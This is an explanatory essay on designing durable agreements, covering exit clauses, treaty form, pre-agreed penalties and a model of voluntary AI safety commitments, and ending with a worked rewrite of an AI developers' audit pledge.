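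Notice periods give the other parties time to respond to such a threat. The United States once gave notice that it would leave a convention on airlines' liability, obtained the changes it wanted, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* suggests that members may also be more likely to reform an organisation after a powerful state leaves.

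Drafters can require a state to give reasons as well as notice before withdrawing, or forbid withdrawal for the first few years. Helfer describes a tradeoff in how strictly to limit exit. Easy exit persuades more states to join and may let them accept deeper commitments, but it also lets them leave when the commitment becomes inconvenient. Members who expect others to leave will invest less in complying. If exit is too hard, some states won't join, and others may break the rules when complying becomes more burdensome.

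The right balance between attracting members and making it hard to leave depends on whether one member's compliance is still useful after others leave. Suppose ten companies would join a pledge that is easy to leave, and each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving within five years. If the pledge were hard to leave, only six would join, but each would have a 5 per cent chance of leaving in that time.

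| | Easy exit | Strict exit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that join | 10 | 6 |
| Expected number left after five years | 7 | 5.7 |
| Chance that nobody leaves, if they decide independently | 3% | 74% |

Easy exit is better for a pledge to hire auditors, because each additional audit adds value, but strict exit is better for a pause that each company will keep only while all the others do, provided that the four companies outside the agreement aren't important rivals.

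### Do stronger forms last longer?

Making an agreement harder to approve might make it last. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. About 5 per cent were treaties approved by the Senate, and the rest were executive agreements, most of which rely on ordinary legislation. International law treats both as binding, so the study doesn't compare binding agreements with voluntary ones.

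Nyarko used survival analysis, which can estimate how long agreements last even when some are still in force at the end of the study. An agreement counted as ended when the State Department stopped listing it as in force, which happened to 20 per cent of them. The main model estimates how much being a treaty rather than an executive agreement changes the risk of ending, after allowing for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate. A typical agreement from 1982 had an estimated 15 per cent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and 50 per cent if it was an executive agreement.

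This doesn't necessarily mean that the form made treaties last. Presidents may choose treaties only for promises that matter to them, because winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and favours. Nyarko favours this kind of explanation, in which choosing a treaty signals commitment. If it is right, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. On Nyarko's estimates, a treaty's risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when support was low, and 31 per cent when it was high. The difference is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary.

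Planned expiry may also explain part of the gap, because the models don't control for whether an agreement had an end date, and one that expires on schedule counts the same as one that a government abandons. The legal form also did little to stop George W. Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved. Much of the difference therefore probably arises because committed presidents choose the stronger form. A government can still show partners that it is serious by accepting a demanding approval procedure, but imposing one on a reluctant government is more likely to produce no agreement than a durable one.

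### Penalties accepted in advance

Parties can also agree beforehand on the penalty for a breach. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models a trade agreement that lets a government under unusual political pressure break its commitments for a while if it accepts an agreed penalty. In the model, this makes the agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided the penalty is neither too low nor too high.

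For example, a safety rule might normally cost a company 2 million a year but 15 million in a crisis. With a penalty of 1 million, the company would never comply. With a penalty of 6 million, it would comply in normal years and pay the penalty in a crisis. A penalty of 20 million would make it comply every year, but the company might refuse to sign the agreement. The 6 million penalty suits a rule that can safely lapse for a year, but not one where a single breach could cause a disaster.

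Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in Koremenos's sample provide for punishment, but far fewer of those on security and the environment do. Koremenos (2011) argues that states sometimes omit formal penalties on purpose and rely on informal ones. She contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment clause, with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which set out detailed penalties. Members can also escape written penalties by withdrawing, as Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol showed, so a deposit they pay when they join is harder to escape than a fine they owe later.

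### Voluntary to join, but costly to break

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares penalties that developers accept with penalties that apply to everyone. In its model, two developers race for a prize. In each round, a developer either pays to follow safety rules or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

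Suppose skipping the rules makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that other costs hardly matter. If two developers both skip the rules, they share the prize in two-thirds of the time, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round if no disaster happens. If the probability of disaster is p, both do better by following the rules when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, or when p is above one third.

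But a careless developer also wins the whole prize against a careful rival. If the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, a careless developer wins three-quarters of the prize on average and a careful one wins a quarter. Carelessness is therefore the better choice until p reaches about 78 per cent, where 1.5 × 3 × (1 − p) falls to 1.

| Probability of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What competition favours |
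|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping the rules | Skipping the rules |
| 33–78% | Following the rules | Skipping the rules |
| Above 78% | Following the rules | Following the rules |

A blanket penalty slows down any developer that skips the rules. If it is strong and easy to impose, it also discourages the risks in the top row, which the developers would gain from taking. The alternative is to let the two developers agree beforehand to follow the rules, and to penalise only a developer that breaks the agreement. If one refuses to agree, its rival skips the rules too, so it can't overtake a careful competitor by refusing. Here a safeguard depends on the rival's promise, whereas in AI companies' if-then promises it depends on a model's abilities.

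Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tended to copy the more successful ones. With voluntary agreements, developers still took risks when disaster was unlikely. When disaster was moderately likely, they followed the rules more often than they did under penalties alone, for most penalty strengths. The results were similar whether a rival or an outside institution imposed the penalty. When punishing a rival set the punisher back a lot and had little effect, some developers agreed to the rules and then broke them.

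The result assumes that everyone can see who broke the agreement and that developers meet in pairs. With ten developers, a single refusal might release the other nine. It also assumes that the regulator imposing the blanket penalty can't tell how high the risk is, because a regulator that knew could penalise only the dangerous cases. Most importantly, it assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer. If a disaster also harmed the public, being careful would be better at much lower probabilities of disaster, and the freedom to refuse would be harder to defend. The model therefore suits an industry that bears its own risks better than it suits frontier AI. It also doesn't support pledges without penalties, because a developer in the model that chooses to commit is then bound.

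### Rewriting a pledge to hire auditors

Suppose a country's ten largest AI developers sign a one-page pledge to arrange "appropriate" independent audits of their safety controls "as soon as practicable" and to share lessons "where suitable". A company could keep this promise for years without hiring an auditor. The table shows how a drafter might rewrite the pledge.

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
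| Date | "As soon as practicable" | The first audit covers July to December 2027, and each later audit covers a full year |
| Standard | "Appropriate" audits | Every auditor checks the same 40 controls. The national standards body lists them by 31 March 2027, or a draft list attached to the pledge applies |
| Result | Lessons shared "where suitable" | By 30 April 2028 the auditor publishes a pass or fail for each control, marks any redactions and lists what it couldn't examine |
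| Penalty | None | Each company deposits $20 million and loses $5 million for each audit that isn't published on time |
| Exit | At any time | A company gives 12 months' notice with reasons, and completes any audit that has begun |
| If too few comply | Nothing | If fewer than eight of the ten publish on time, yearly audits become compulsory for all ten from January 2029 |

The companies can't create the last rule themselves, because a pledge can't bind a company that leaves it. The legislature would have to pass a short act at the same time that takes effect only if a regulator counts fewer than eight complete audits. A higher threshold would make the law more likely to take effect. If all ten companies had to publish audits to avoid the law, one company's failure to publish would bring it into force, whereas one company can block a pledge that needs all ten to join before it begins. Drafters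 who want the law should therefore choose a high number, but companies will lobby for a low one.

If an audit costs $4 million, the $5 million penalty is enough to make most companies publish, but not a company that expects a bad result to cost it $30 million in sales. If only one or two companies are in that position, they can lose part of their deposits and the law still won't apply to them.

The legislature could defeat the plan by postponing the act in early 2028, when companies that expect to miss the deadline will be lobbying hardest. Those companies would need a majority to postpone it, whereas under the original pledge they would only have to block a new bill. The standards body could choose 40 easy controls, and an auditor that wants to be hired again could approve doubtful ones. A court could strike the act down. A developer founded after the signing, or one based abroad, would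 not be among the ten.

A company could also publish a failed audit and release its model the next day, because neither version of the pledge requires it to wait. The drafters could require a delay, but some of the ten would probably then refuse to sign.
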